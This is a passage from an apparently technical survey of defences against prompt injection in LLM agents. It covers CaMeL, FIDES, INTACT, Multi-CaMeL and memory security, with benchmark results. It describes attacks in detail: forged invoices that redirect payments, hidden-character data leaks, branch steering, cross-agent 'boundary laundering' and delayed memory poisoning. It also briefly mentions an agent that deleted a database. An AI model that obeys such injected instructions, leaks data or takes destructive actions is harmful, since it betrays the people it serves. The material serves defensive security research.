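To write such a program, the planner has to know the format of each result in advance. CaMeL's planner writes the code that picks out a date, for example, before any output exists, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output first and find the field that contains it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL reached reasonable utility, and they report that the original CaMeL tests needed the same addition. Writing these descriptions is a one-time job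 for a company's own tools but harder for a service with poor documentation.

A complete program can also be checked before any tool runs, when there is nothing to undo. The CaMeLoT system of Nikolaou and colleagues translates the program into a map of its possible paths and searches for a path that breaks a rule. For instance, a security team may require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If some path skips the approval, the planner receives a description of that path and tries again.

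### The invoice payment as a plan

In the two-model design, the planner could turn the clerk's request to pay Northgate Paper's £4,200 invoice into this plan:

```python
email = find_email(sender="Northgate Paper", received="today")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Extract the details", email, Bill)
pay(account=bill.account_number, amount=4200)
set_status(invoice=bill.invoice_number, status="paid")
```

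The supplier's name and the amount come from the clerk. `email` and `bill` are handles, and `Bill` is a type with an account number and an invoice number.

| Line | What hostile text in the email can affect | What it cannot affect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the email | Nothing, although a forged email may match the search | The search terms |
| 2. Extract the details | Both extracted values | The types of the values, or any later line of the plan |
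| 3. Pay | The account that receives the money | The amount, or the number of payments |
| 4. Update the status | Which invoice the agent marks as paid | The new status |

This plan prevents some of the attacks from earlier sections. A hidden instruction to send out other suppliers' bank details has no effect because no line in the plan sends an email. An instruction to pay a second invoice for £4,900 also fails because the plan has only one payment, for £4,200. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) derives the general result that an injection cannot add a call, using a formal model of the two-model design.

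But the attacker can still get the £4,200 by attacking the data flow. He sends a forged invoice in Northgate's name with his own account number, the quarantined model extracts the number correctly, and the third line pays him. If he is an approved supplier, the payment service accepts his account too. As a further defence, CaMeL tags each value with its source and permitted readers and checks the tags before each tool call (see the next section).

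A better plan would take the account number from the company's own records:

```python
account = find_supplier("Northgate Paper").account_number
```

If the third line pays this account, hostile text in the email can affect only the invoice number. However, this protection depends on the planner choosing the safer source, which the two-model design doesn't require. A new supplier may also have no record to look up.

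The quarantined model can leak data as well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that replies to an email with information from the user's other messages. The quarantined model needs both the email and the private information to draft the reply. A hostile email can make the model hide extra information in the draft using invisible characters, which a user who checks the draft may not notice. The planner sends the reply without having read the email or the draft. A designer can reduce this risk by giving each quarantined call only the data it needs.

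### When the next step depends on the data

Paying a known invoice is easy to plan. If the clerk instead asks the agent to deal with whatever Northgate sent that morning, the planner can't read the email, which could be an invoice, a complaint or a change of address. It can write a branch for each case and have the quarantined model choose among them. The attacker still can't add an action, but he can influence which branch the agent takes.

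*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the two-model design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes one long plan with many alternative branches, and at each fork a separate check compares a hypothesis with the screen. Although every branch comes from the trusted planner, an attacker can display a fake button that makes the agent choose a dangerous one. The paper calls this attack branch steering. It tests redundancy as a mitigation but describes the vulnerability as inherent in systems whose actions depend on data.

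Branches can also leak information. Suppose a plan emails the legal department if a private document mentions a lawsuit, and does nothing otherwise. Anyone who can see whether the email goes out learns whether the document mentions a lawsuit, even if the email is blank. In the formal model of *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a plan that branches on the quarantined model's answer can leak information this way even when every value carries a tag.

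Other systems produce the plan in stages. According to Girrens and Wang, f-secure generates steps one at a time but keeps untrusted results away from its planner. It does not check the integrity of every argument, so the executor may still use untrusted data in a step the planner has already written. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes FIDES, which hides values behind variables and uses quarantined models to handle tasks that depend on data.

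*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, a defence that checks an agent's web requests and MCP calls. The paper leaves open how a planner that can't see the screen should recover from an unexpected state without weakening the boundary. It suggests training planners for this kind of work, because adding contingencies to the prompt would never cover every case.

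Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failed tasks in their tests failed because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result, when the plan was already fixed. They also describe a less visible failure. One agent asked another for data about a particular machine or period, the data was unavailable, and the second agent returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The plan continued unchanged, whereas an ordinary agent might have noticed the substitution.

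An agent cannot plan some tasks without seeing the data. If a user asks it to follow the installation guide on a web page, the steps exist only in the untrusted text. Someone must then either trust the page or approve each step.

### Reading a web page one element at a time

Web browsing is particularly hard to plan in advance, because an agent usually has to look at a page to find what to click. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) proposes INTACT, a system that lets the model read untrusted text, but only one page element at a time, such as a link, a button or a text field. Ordinary browsing agents give the model the whole page at once, so text in an advertisement on a shop's page can lead the agent to click the shop's checkout button.

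INTACT works in four steps:

1. As the page loads, INTACT records who created or changed each element and what the element can do. A link can open a page, for example, while a plain paragraph can't do anything.
2. A model call receives the user's request, the code of one element and a log of the operations chosen so far. The log contains no text from other elements. The model answers whether the task needs this element and, if so, whether to click, type or select.
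3. The orchestrator applies the answer to that element only, and rejects it if the element does not support the operation.
4. If the element comes from a third party, such as an advertiser, the orchestrator asks the user before acting on it.

A page can have thousands of elements, so a first stage divides the page into chunks of about 1,500 characters. The model reads the chunks, picks the most relevant one, and works through its elements in order.

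On 1,270 real web pages, a browser's standard records attributed an average of 10% of elements to third parties, while INTACT's record of who wrote what attributed 22.7%. Most of the difference came from outside scripts that write content into the site's own page. The browser treats this content as the site's, so an agent that relied on the browser's records would trust it.

Iqbal tested the defence on 1,091 of these pages, with one planted attack on each. He told the model to obey injected instructions, so the test measures how much damage a fully deceived model can do. A conventional planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks led the model to propose a step, and each of those steps would have needed the user's consent.

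The result depended on the attacker's goal. In 545 cases, the attacker tried to make the agent act on someone else's element. With INTACT, the model proposed a step in 8 of these, each time a click on the attacker's note, which the orchestrator would reject because the note is not clickable. In the other 546 cases, the attacker tried to make the agent copy data from the page into the attacker's text field. The model proposed some step on the attacker's elements in 132 of these, but it never copied the data, because the call that handled the field had not received the data. In one case it guessed the first word. The conventional planner copied the data 345 times.

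The comparison of 12.8% with 73.1% assumes that users refuse the requests they should refuse and do not tire of answering them. Such fatigue is less likely with INTACT because 979 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks would not have needed any request. In about half of the rest, the request concerned a cookie or consent dialog.

The loss of utility is harder to measure. Iqbal reports that isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks. In these 40 tasks, an LLM judge rated the conventional plan appropriate and INTACT's plan inappropriate. But the share is 6.5% if we count only the 611 tasks in which the judge reached a definite verdict on both plans. The judge also rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones. Iqbal did not run any of the plans, and the same model wrote and judged them, so these figures do not show how many tasks an agent would complete.

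INTACT is also slow. It needed a median of 55 model calls per task instead of one, and 83 seconds instead of 2.5. The cost only about doubled, to less than half a cent. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would cut the time to 12.5 seconds, but he has not built this version.

Iqbal admits several gaps in the isolation. The calls that choose a chunk read all the text in it, so hostile text can lead the agent to the wrong part of the page. The log contains none of the text from the attacker's elements, but it does list operations on them, which can influence later decisions. An attacker can add a decoy, such as a "Continue" button, that makes the task fail. None of these gaps lets the attacker's text direct an action on another element. Some attacks only stop the agent from finishing, and Iqbal leaves those to future work. A script on the page could also tamper with INTACT's records,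 because the script and INTACT run with the same privileges.

INTACT also trusts whatever the site's own server delivers. If a forum's server sends a stranger's comment, INTACT treats the comment as the forum's content, so clicking a link in it would not need the user's consent.

### Agents that send each other messages

Companies sometimes divide a job among several agents. One agent coordinates the work and calls the others as tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a group is safe if every agent uses CaMeL, and found that it is not.

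Their demonstration used three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The attack went as follows:

1. The database agent ran its query and returned the records, including the hostile instruction. Its planner never saw them.
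2. The coordinating agent had its quarantined model summarise the records. Its planner did not see them either.
3. The coordinating agent's program put the summary into a message asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
4. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request. Its planner read the hostile instruction and wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

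Each agent followed a plan that its own planner had written from a request it assumed was trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They prove that in any group with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence an agent's plan. The proof assumes that users can request any available tool and ask for one tool's result to go into the next call.

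Multi-CaMeL solves this by splitting each message into two parts. The `message` part contains instructions, which the receiving planner reads. The `variables` part contains data, which the receiving program can use by name but its planner can't see. In the example, the `message` would contain the instruction for the notification agent to send the provided content to the recipient, and the summary would go in `variables`. The sending agent's interpreter enforces the split by rejecting any `message` that depends on a tool's output.

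Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the defence on MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark they built that keeps AgentDojo's user tasks and attacked runs but divides each workplace's tools among two to four specialised agents. They tested five models without any policies on tagged values, so the results reflect only the separation.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
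| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from using CaMeL in each agent. Attacks still succeeded in about nine of the 4,745 runs across the five models, all through boundary laundering. This does not show that boundary laundering is rare in practice, because AgentDojo's attacks were not written to exploit messages between agents. The absence of successful attacks on GPT-5.5 without any defence is also weak evidence of safety because, as Peters-Gill and colleagues point out, adaptive attackers in large tests have succeeded against every leading model.

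On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance jobs for several agents, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Splitting the messages lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two. Most of the loss therefore comes from planning without seeing the data, and a company that accepts this loss gives up little more by also protecting the messages. The overall loss tends to be smaller with more capable models.

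The guarantee applies only to groups arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes requests from one other agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave open how to protect agents that share a memory or write to each other freely. Their interpreter also inherits a flaw from CaMeL. If a program sets a variable to one of two values depending on untrusted data, the interpreter can still treat the variable as trusted. An attacker who controls that data could then influence the `message` part, but only by choosing between wordings the sending planner wrote.

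## Security labels that follow data to each action

A two-model agent can still pay £4,200 into an attacker's account, because the plan passes the account number from the email to the payment service and nothing checks where the number came from. Information-flow control adds this check. The orchestrator gives every value a label that records who could have written it and who may read it. It derives each new value's label from the labels of the values used to produce it, and checks the labels before each tool call.

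### How labels combine

Information-flow control is much older than LLMs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to agents. The integrity part of a value's label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A value is untrusted if an outsider could have written or altered it. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the value.

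The notation $a \sqsubseteq b$ means that label $b$ is at least as restrictive as label $a$. Untrusted data has fewer permitted uses than trusted data, so $\mathrm{T} \sqsubseteq \mathrm{U}$. A label with fewer readers is likewise more restrictive than one with more. When a program combines two values, the result gets the join of their labels, written $\sqcup$:

$$(i_1, R_1) \sqcup (i_2, R_2) = (i_1 \sqcup i_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2), \qquad \mathrm{T} \sqcup \mathrm{U} = \mathrm{U}$$

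Here $i$ is the integrity and $R$ is the set of readers. A result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. Suppose the clerk and Northgate Paper may read Northgate's email, while the clerk and the purchasing staff may read the supplier database. Only the clerk may then read a message that draws on both, so the agent can't send it to Northgate.

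Nobody can say exactly which part of its input made a model produce a given answer, so the orchestrator labels the answer with the join of the labels on everything in the model's context. This is safe but often stricter than necessary. For example, a summary of a trusted report is labeled untrusted if a stranger's email was in the same context. Costa and colleagues mention a refinement, from earlier work that several of them co-wrote, which finds the inputs that influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those alone.

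### The test at a tool call

A tool call has one label for the decision to make it and one for each argument. The decision's label $\ell_f$ comes from the context in which the planner chose the call. For a tool with serious effects, such as a payment, the strict policy requires the join of all these labels to be trusted:

$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell_1 \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \ell_n = (\mathrm{T}, \cdot)$$

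For a tool that sends data out, a second policy requires every recipient to be among the data's permitted readers. This policy prevents a message from carrying the company's records to an outsider, although a hostile email can still trigger a message. A designer can require both policies, or let a trusted decision override the list of readers on the assumption that the user meant to disclose the data.

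The strict payment policy gives these results for the £4,200 invoice:

| How the agent gets the account number | Decision to pay | Amount | Account number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quarantined model extracts it from the email | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Refused |
| The plan looks it up in the supplier database | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted | Allowed |
| The planner reads the email, then looks it up | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted | Refused |

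In the second row, the agent looks up the supplier using the name in the clerk's request. If the agent took the name from the email instead, the result would be untrusted even though the database is trusted, because the sender would have chosen which record the agent retrieved.

The last line of the earlier plan also needs to change. It uses the invoice number from the email to mark an invoice as paid, which a strict policy on status changes would block. The plan can instead search the database for Northgate's unpaid invoice of £4,200.

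All of this works only if the data in the database is trustworthy. If an employee has copied a new account number from a forged email into Northgate's record, the system labels the number trusted and the payment goes through.

### A new supplier and the raising of trust

If Northgate is a new supplier, the lookup finds no record, and the only account number is the one in the email. The orchestrator then refuses the payment. This is inconvenient but sensible, because a forged invoice from an invented supplier would look the same.

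Someone then has to deliberately raise the number's trust level, which security researchers call endorsement. The clerk could confirm the account by calling Northgate on a phone number that didn't come from the email. An authorised colleague would then add the account to the database, and later payments would use that trusted record. For secrets, the corresponding step is declassification, which allows more readers to see a value.

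An endorsement is only as reliable as the check behind it. A format check, for example, would accept the attacker's account number. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after a classifier finds no prompt injection in it, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. Such a classifier would also accept a forged invoice that contains no instructions.

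### How FIDES keeps the context trusted

The third row of the table shows the main difficulty with labels. In the ordinary loop, every result stays in the context, so the context's label is the join of the labels of all messages so far. That label can become more restrictive but never less. After the agent reads one stranger's email, every later decision is untrusted, even one unrelated to the email.

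FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, avoids this by hiding only the data that would make the context's label more restrictive. Suppose the clerk asks it to deal with whatever Northgate sent that morning:

1. The clerk's request is trusted, so the context starts as trusted.
2. The planner calls the mailbox tool, and the orchestrator labels each field of the email separately. It can trust the arrival time, which the company's own server recorded, but not the subject or the body.
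3. The orchestrator puts the arrival time into the context. It stores the subject and body in variables and shows the planner only their names.
4. The planner asks the quarantined model what kind of message the body contains, and allows four answers: invoice, complaint, change of address or other. The software blocks any output outside this list, a technique called constrained decoding.
5. The orchestrator stores the answer in a new variable. Its label records that the answer is untrusted and that it has only four possible values.
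6. The planner inspects this variable, learns that the message is an invoice, and looks for a matching unpaid invoice in the database.

An answer with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information, so this one, with four possible words, carries at most two. The attacker can choose which word the planner sees but can't write instructions to it. FIDES adds the answer's type to the label and ranks types by how much information they can carry, with yes-or-no answers below longer lists and free text at the top. A policy can then allow a payment that depended on a short answer and refuse one that depended on free text.

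The type does not record how many short answers the planner has seen, because the join of two yes-or-no labels is still a yes-or-no label. A planner that inspects fifty such answers gives the attacker fifty choices.

The planner may also open the whole body. The context then becomes untrusted, and the orchestrator blocks any later payments. Unlike CaMeL's planner, FIDES's planner can decide each step as it goes, but what it reads can restrict its later actions.

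### What FIDES achieved in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The tested version could open variables and query the quarantined model but didn't include constrained decoding.

With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With FIDES but no policy checks, 21 still succeeded, because the planner could open a hostile text and continue. With policy checks, no attacks succeeded. AgentDojo recorded three successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues reclassified them after inspecting them. They found, for example, that one of AgentDojo's checks counts an attack as successful when the agent requests a forbidden invitation, even if the policy blocks it.

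They also exclude attacks that change only what the agent tells the user. For example, one injection makes the agent recommend a particular hotel. FIDES doesn't prevent this because the agent makes no forbidden tool call and leaks no private data, but the user may still book the hotel.

The share of tasks completed without an attack, using o1, shows the cost:

| Suite | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
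|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 44% | 61% |

Hiding data in variables recovers about 16 of the 40 percentage points that an ordinary agent loses to label checks. FIDES completes an average of 78% of tasks with its checks switched off, so about 6 points of its remaining loss come from the difficulty of working with variables and about 17 from the checks. SPA, a system described in a later section, also completes fewer tasks when it enforces labels.

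Many of these refusals are intended. The agent has to read data before it can choose its next step in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, compared with 5% in Workspace and 10% in Travel. Several banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions inside. The file is untrusted, so reading it taints the context and the orchestrator blocks the transfer.

The tested policy for sending money was weaker than the strict rule used for the invoice above. It required a trusted decision but ignored the labels of the arguments, so it would have sent money to the account number in a forged email as long as the planner had not read the email. Zero successful attacks is therefore good evidence that FIDES stops calls the user never asked for, but not that it protects the account number in a payment the user did request. The strict rule would protect that number, but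 it would also block the AgentDojo task of paying a bill whose account number comes from a text file.

### Counting the approvals a person has to give

When the label test fails, the orchestrator can ask a person to approve the call instead of abandoning the task. Many commercial agents already ask for approval before every consequential action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, published by a Microsoft-led group in February 2026, argues that earlier comparisons were unfair because they measured labelled agents that had no human help against unlabelled agents that would need constant approval in practice.

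The paper measures this need in two ways. Let $v(\tau_i)$ be the number of calls in the agent's run on task $i$ that fail the policy check, and let $S$ be the set of tasks, out of $n$, that it completes:

$$\text{HITL load} = \sum_{i \in S} v(\tau_i), \qquad \text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i \in S : v(\tau_i) \le k \,\}\bigr|$$

HITL (human-in-the-loop) load is the total number of approvals needed across the completed tasks. TCR@$k$ is the share of tasks the agent completes with at most $k$ approvals each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes without any approvals. For an agent without labels, every consequential call counts as needing approval.

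The paper also presents PRUDENTIA, which adds three things to FIDES:

- The planner knows its context's label and each tool's policy, so it can look for steps that will pass the test.
- Before it opens a variable, it has to explain why this is necessary and list the calls it intends to make next.
- It can ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving each action that follows.

For example, an email may list ten jobs that each require a consequential call. If the user endorses the email once, the agent can do all ten without asking the user to approve each call. If no consequential call will follow, the planner can open the email without asking the user. PRUDENTIA has no similar shortcut for secrets, because whether the agent may send a private fact usually depends on the particular message.

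On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, but PRUDENTIA also completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). This approval load leaves out failed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing at tasks that need many approvals, a flaw that TCR@$k$ does not have.

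The researchers also used WASP, a benchmark in which agents browse simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. Injections diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of runs, depending on the site and the model. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals in these runs. But WASP has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither depends on what other people have written.

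Both measures assume that the user approves the right things. A mistake matters more when it is an endorsement, because once a user endorses a hostile email, the agent can act on the email's instructions without asking again. The paper acknowledges that frequent prompts make people careless and leaves the design of better prompts to future work.

Labels also can't replace approvals that guard against the model's own errors. The PocketOS agent deleted a database with no hostile text in its context, so an integrity check would probably have allowed the deletion.

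### Leaks through branching

The lawsuit email in the previous section revealed a secret through the branch the plan took. Labels usually miss such leaks, because they follow the values a program copies or combines, not its decisions. Suppose the company keeps a confidential list of suppliers it intends to drop, and the agent runs this program:

```python
if on_drop_list("Northgate Paper"):
    send(to="Northgate Paper", text="We will reply on Friday")
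else:
    send(to="Northgate Paper", text="We will reply today")
```

Both messages are fixed text that anyone may read, so either one passes the label test. But if Northgate knows how the program works, it can tell from the message whether it is on the list, a leak of one bit. An eight-digit account number holds about 27 bits, so 27 such messages could reveal the whole number.

The formal guarantee behind FIDES allows this. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two states of the company's data that look the same to an outsider, written $d_1 =_{\mathrm{L}} d_2$, and let $g$ be the sequence of operations that a run performs on the data. FIDES enforces explicit secrecy:

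$$d_1 =_{\mathrm{L}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\mathrm{L}} g(d_2)$$

The same operations $g$ appear on both sides, so the definition never compares a run that sends "Friday" with a run that sends "today". A stronger property, noninterference, lets each state lead to its own operations $g_1$ and $g_2$:

$$d_1 =_{\mathrm{L}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g_1(d_1) =_{\mathrm{L}} g_2(d_2)$$

The example program violates noninterference. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive for agents, because an agent that had read anything secret could call almost no tools whose effects an outsider can see. They note that web browsers and a well-known data-tracking system for phones also enforce weaker properties.

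### Machine-checked verdicts on two-model agents

Noninterference also rules out some agents that do exactly what their users want. For example, a user may authorise a calendar assistant to send her free hours to anyone who requests a meeting. What outsiders receive then depends on her private data.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proposes a different test. It compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys outside text. The agent is relatively secure if an attacker who can tell two secrets apart using an injection could also tell them apart by sending some input to the reference agent. An injection that makes the assistant send its calendar doesn't violate this condition, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained the calendar anyway, but one that makes it add a password reset code does, because no input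 would get the code from the reference agent.

The paper applies the test to 25 small model agents in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Its verdicts on the two-model design show what labels add:

| Two-model agent | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Leaks | The quarantined model can copy the user's private notes into an answer that the plan sends |
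| Labels checked before sending | Secure, whatever the quarantined model does | The check refuses any message that contains private data |
| Labels checked, but the attacker can see refused requests | Leaks | The refused request contains the private answer |
| Labels checked, and the plan branches on an answer | Leaks | The answer depends on the notes and determines whether the plan sends 0 or 1 |

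The check that makes the agent secure blocks the honest reply along with the malicious one, so no message reaches the outsider. The labels in these models correspond to CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which labels values with the conditions that led to them and is meant to close the branching leak. The paper doesn't test strict mode.

A more general theorem shows that injections add no leaks to any plan if the orchestrator permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call at the first untrusted read. The paper notes that this is the trusted-decision test with one label for the whole context. If the orchestrator withdraws the tools even slightly later, an injected call can get through. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model doesn't use a secret to decide when to obey the injection.

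The verdicts also show that a user should approve one exact message rather than the next use of a tool, because an injected call can use up the broader approval first and send private data. Even with exact approval, an attacker who can time the message may learn whether a secret equals the approved text.

These proofs cover only leaks, not attacks such as a forged invoice that redirects a payment. Some of the verdicts of "secure" also apply only to the specific attack in the model.

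### Checking a plan before it runs

The checks described so far run at each tool call, after earlier calls have taken effect. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' system for searching a CaMeL program for rule-breaking paths, can apply some of these checks in advance. It assigns each variable one of four trust levels based on its source, from most to least trusted: fixed or trusted data, the user's request, untrusted tools, and the quarantined model. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted level among them.

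CaMeLoT expresses rules in computation tree logic, which describes what may happen along the possible paths of a program. Its rule for payments is:

$$\mathbf{AG}\bigl(\texttt{call\_send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\texttt{recipient\_tainted} \lor \texttt{amount\_tainted})\bigr)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", so the rule forbids any path that leads to a payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. The original invoice plan breaks this rule because the account number comes from the quarantined model. CaMeLoT can reject the plan before anything opens the mailbox, and the planner can then write a new one that uses the supplier database.

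CaMeLoT can also check the order of steps and whether a required step ever happens. For example, a security team may require every incident ticket to be closed or passed on before the agent finishes. A check at each tool call can't easily enforce this, because no single call breaks the rule. A company could also require a status update after every payment. This would catch a plan that omits the update, but not a database failure after the payment.

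CaMeL's runtime checks still have to handle facts that are unknown until the plan runs, such as an account number or the list of people who may read a particular document. CaMeLoT also rejects some safe plans. It treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it may reject a plan because of a sequence of steps that would never occur.

### Who writes the policies

An orchestrator can enforce a policy perfectly and still do harm if the policy is wrong. For the FIDES tests, Costa and colleagues assigned one of three policies to each of 27 tools by hand. They also marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it. A company has no list of future attacks, so it has to work out which outsiders can write to each field. That knowledge is likely to be spread among the people who run the mailbox, the database and the payment service.

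Some labels can come from existing records. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, though they note that people may have shared it more widely. Mail servers can also verify some senders' addresses. Labels that leave out such details can make an agent less useful. In one AgentDojo task, a user asked for a password reset link from her mailbox, and FIDES failed to return the right one because its labels did not distinguish trusted senders from strangers.

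The right policy can also depend on the task. A clerk who asks the agent to pay a known supplier needs a different rule from one who asks it to repay a colleague using bank details in the colleague's message. CaMeLoT can extract such requirements from the user's request. A model translates the request into a fixed vocabulary, and ordinary code rejects any requirement that is malformed or names a tool that doesn't exist. The code can't detect a well-formed requirement that misstates what the user wanted.

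Rules that are too loose are harder to find than rules that are too strict, which block legitimate work and lead people to complain. For example, a payment policy that ignores argument labels would process thousands of honest invoices correctly, and the company might discover the mistake only when it pays a forged one.

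## Memory and tool descriptions that persist between tasks

*MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each planner run. Many agents, however, keep notes from one task to use in the next, such as which suppliers a clerk deals with or how the agent solved a problem last week. If an agent saves a stranger's text without its label, later tasks will use that text with no warning that it is untrusted.

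### Stored memory as outside data

A model keeps nothing between tasks on its own. A memory system saves text in a database after each task and adds some of it to the context when a new task begins. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this cycle with two functions. Let $M_k$ be the stored memory after task $k$, $u_k$ the user's request, and $\tau_k$ the full record of the task, including every tool result:

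$$c_k = \rho(M_{k-1}, u_k), \qquad M_k = U(M_{k-1}, \tau_k)$$

The function $\rho$ selects stored text $c_k$ that seems relevant to the request, and the orchestrator adds it to the context. The function $U$ writes the finished task to memory, often after a model has summarised it.

The record $\tau_k$ contains every email and web page the agent read, so an outsider can write to the agent's memory without access to the database. Stored memory therefore counts as external mutable state even when it sits on the company's own server. Summarising can increase the risk, because a claim can become more certain as it enters memory (*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, 2026). For example, an email that asks for payment to a new account might become the note "Northgate has a new account".

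Suppose that on Monday the clerk asks the agent to find Northgate Paper's invoice and remember the details. The email is a forgery. It has the attacker's account number on it and a hidden instruction to send copies of all invoices to an outside address. Nothing goes wrong on Monday, because the agent only reads and stores. On Tuesday the clerk asks it to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. Girrens and Wang distinguish two attacks that can follow:

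- In a delayed planning attack, the planner reads the stored email and follows the hidden instruction, so Tuesday's plan includes a message to the attacker.
- In a delayed execution attack, the planner never sees the email and writes the correct steps, but the plan fills the account field with the stored number.

Hiding stored text from the planner prevents the delayed planning attack but doesn't stop the account number. The orchestrator can stop the number only if Monday's label is still attached to it.

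### How far one stored instruction reaches

Yang and colleagues measured delayed attacks on five open-source memory systems. They joined AgentDojo tasks into 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks. The attacker's only action in each sequence was to add one hostile text to a tool result during the first task. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, started each later task with an empty context, so the text could reach later tasks only through memory. The second round used hostile text that another model had repeatedly rewritten to suit each memory system. The table gives the results for the original text, then for the rewritten text.

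| Memory system | Later tasks in which the text came back | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Sequences with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8%, 93.4% | 21.0%, 44.0% | 45.7%, 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 33.4%, 30.6% | 7.8%, 9.3% | 24.7%, 30.1% |
| Letta | 64.9%, 72.2% | 15.3%, 46.3% | 16.7%, 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 56.7%, 71.7% | 7.9%, 21.0% | 14.5%, 39.8% |
| Memora | 86.2%, 92.8% | 20.4%, 29.8% | 38.7%, 66.7% |

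All five systems stored the hostile text, or some version of it, in most runs. They differed mainly in what they returned. A-MEM searches fuller notes of past tasks, while Graphiti returns short facts about how things are related. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti stored the attack word for word, but the facts it returned didn't include it. This kind of filtering is accidental, and the attack still got through in a quarter of Graphiti's sequences.

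When the agent acted on the hostile instruction, the memory system recorded that action too, and later tasks could retrieve the new record along with the original. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries make the instruction look like an established requirement.

The attack became less effective over time and when the memory already held other conversations, but it still sometimes worked. In longer sequences that mixed the four AgentDojo workplaces, more than 30 tasks later, agents using Letta still acted on the text in about 15% of tasks. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta's rate dropped to zero. Memora had the highest rate, at 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of its runs contained at least one successful attack.

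None of these agents had a defence. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that the obvious one, inspecting each entry before storing it, becomes much less effective once an attack is more than a plainly corrupted entry. For example, two harmless-looking entries may do damage only when the agent retrieves them together. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measured an average attack success rate of 50.46% across two agents and found that existing defences against prompt injection did not solve the problem. It says that stored entries are retrieved without any check of where they came from.

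### Storing descriptions, values and labels separately

SPA, the system that Girrens and Wang built, combines planning in advance with labels that last between requests. It divides each stored result into three parts:

- The description gives the data's format, what it represents, why the plan produced it and which request it came from.
- The value is the data itself, such as the details of an invoice.
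- The label records the value's integrity and confidentiality, as in FIDES.

The planner receives only the description. To decide whether Monday's result is useful on Tuesday, it needs to know that the result is Northgate's invoice and contains an account number, but not the number itself. The planner wrote the description on Monday, as part of a plan made before anything opened the mailbox, so the email's text could not get into it.

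SPA handles each request as follows:

1. The orchestrator gives the planner the request, the earlier requests in the session, the tool descriptions and the descriptions of stored results.
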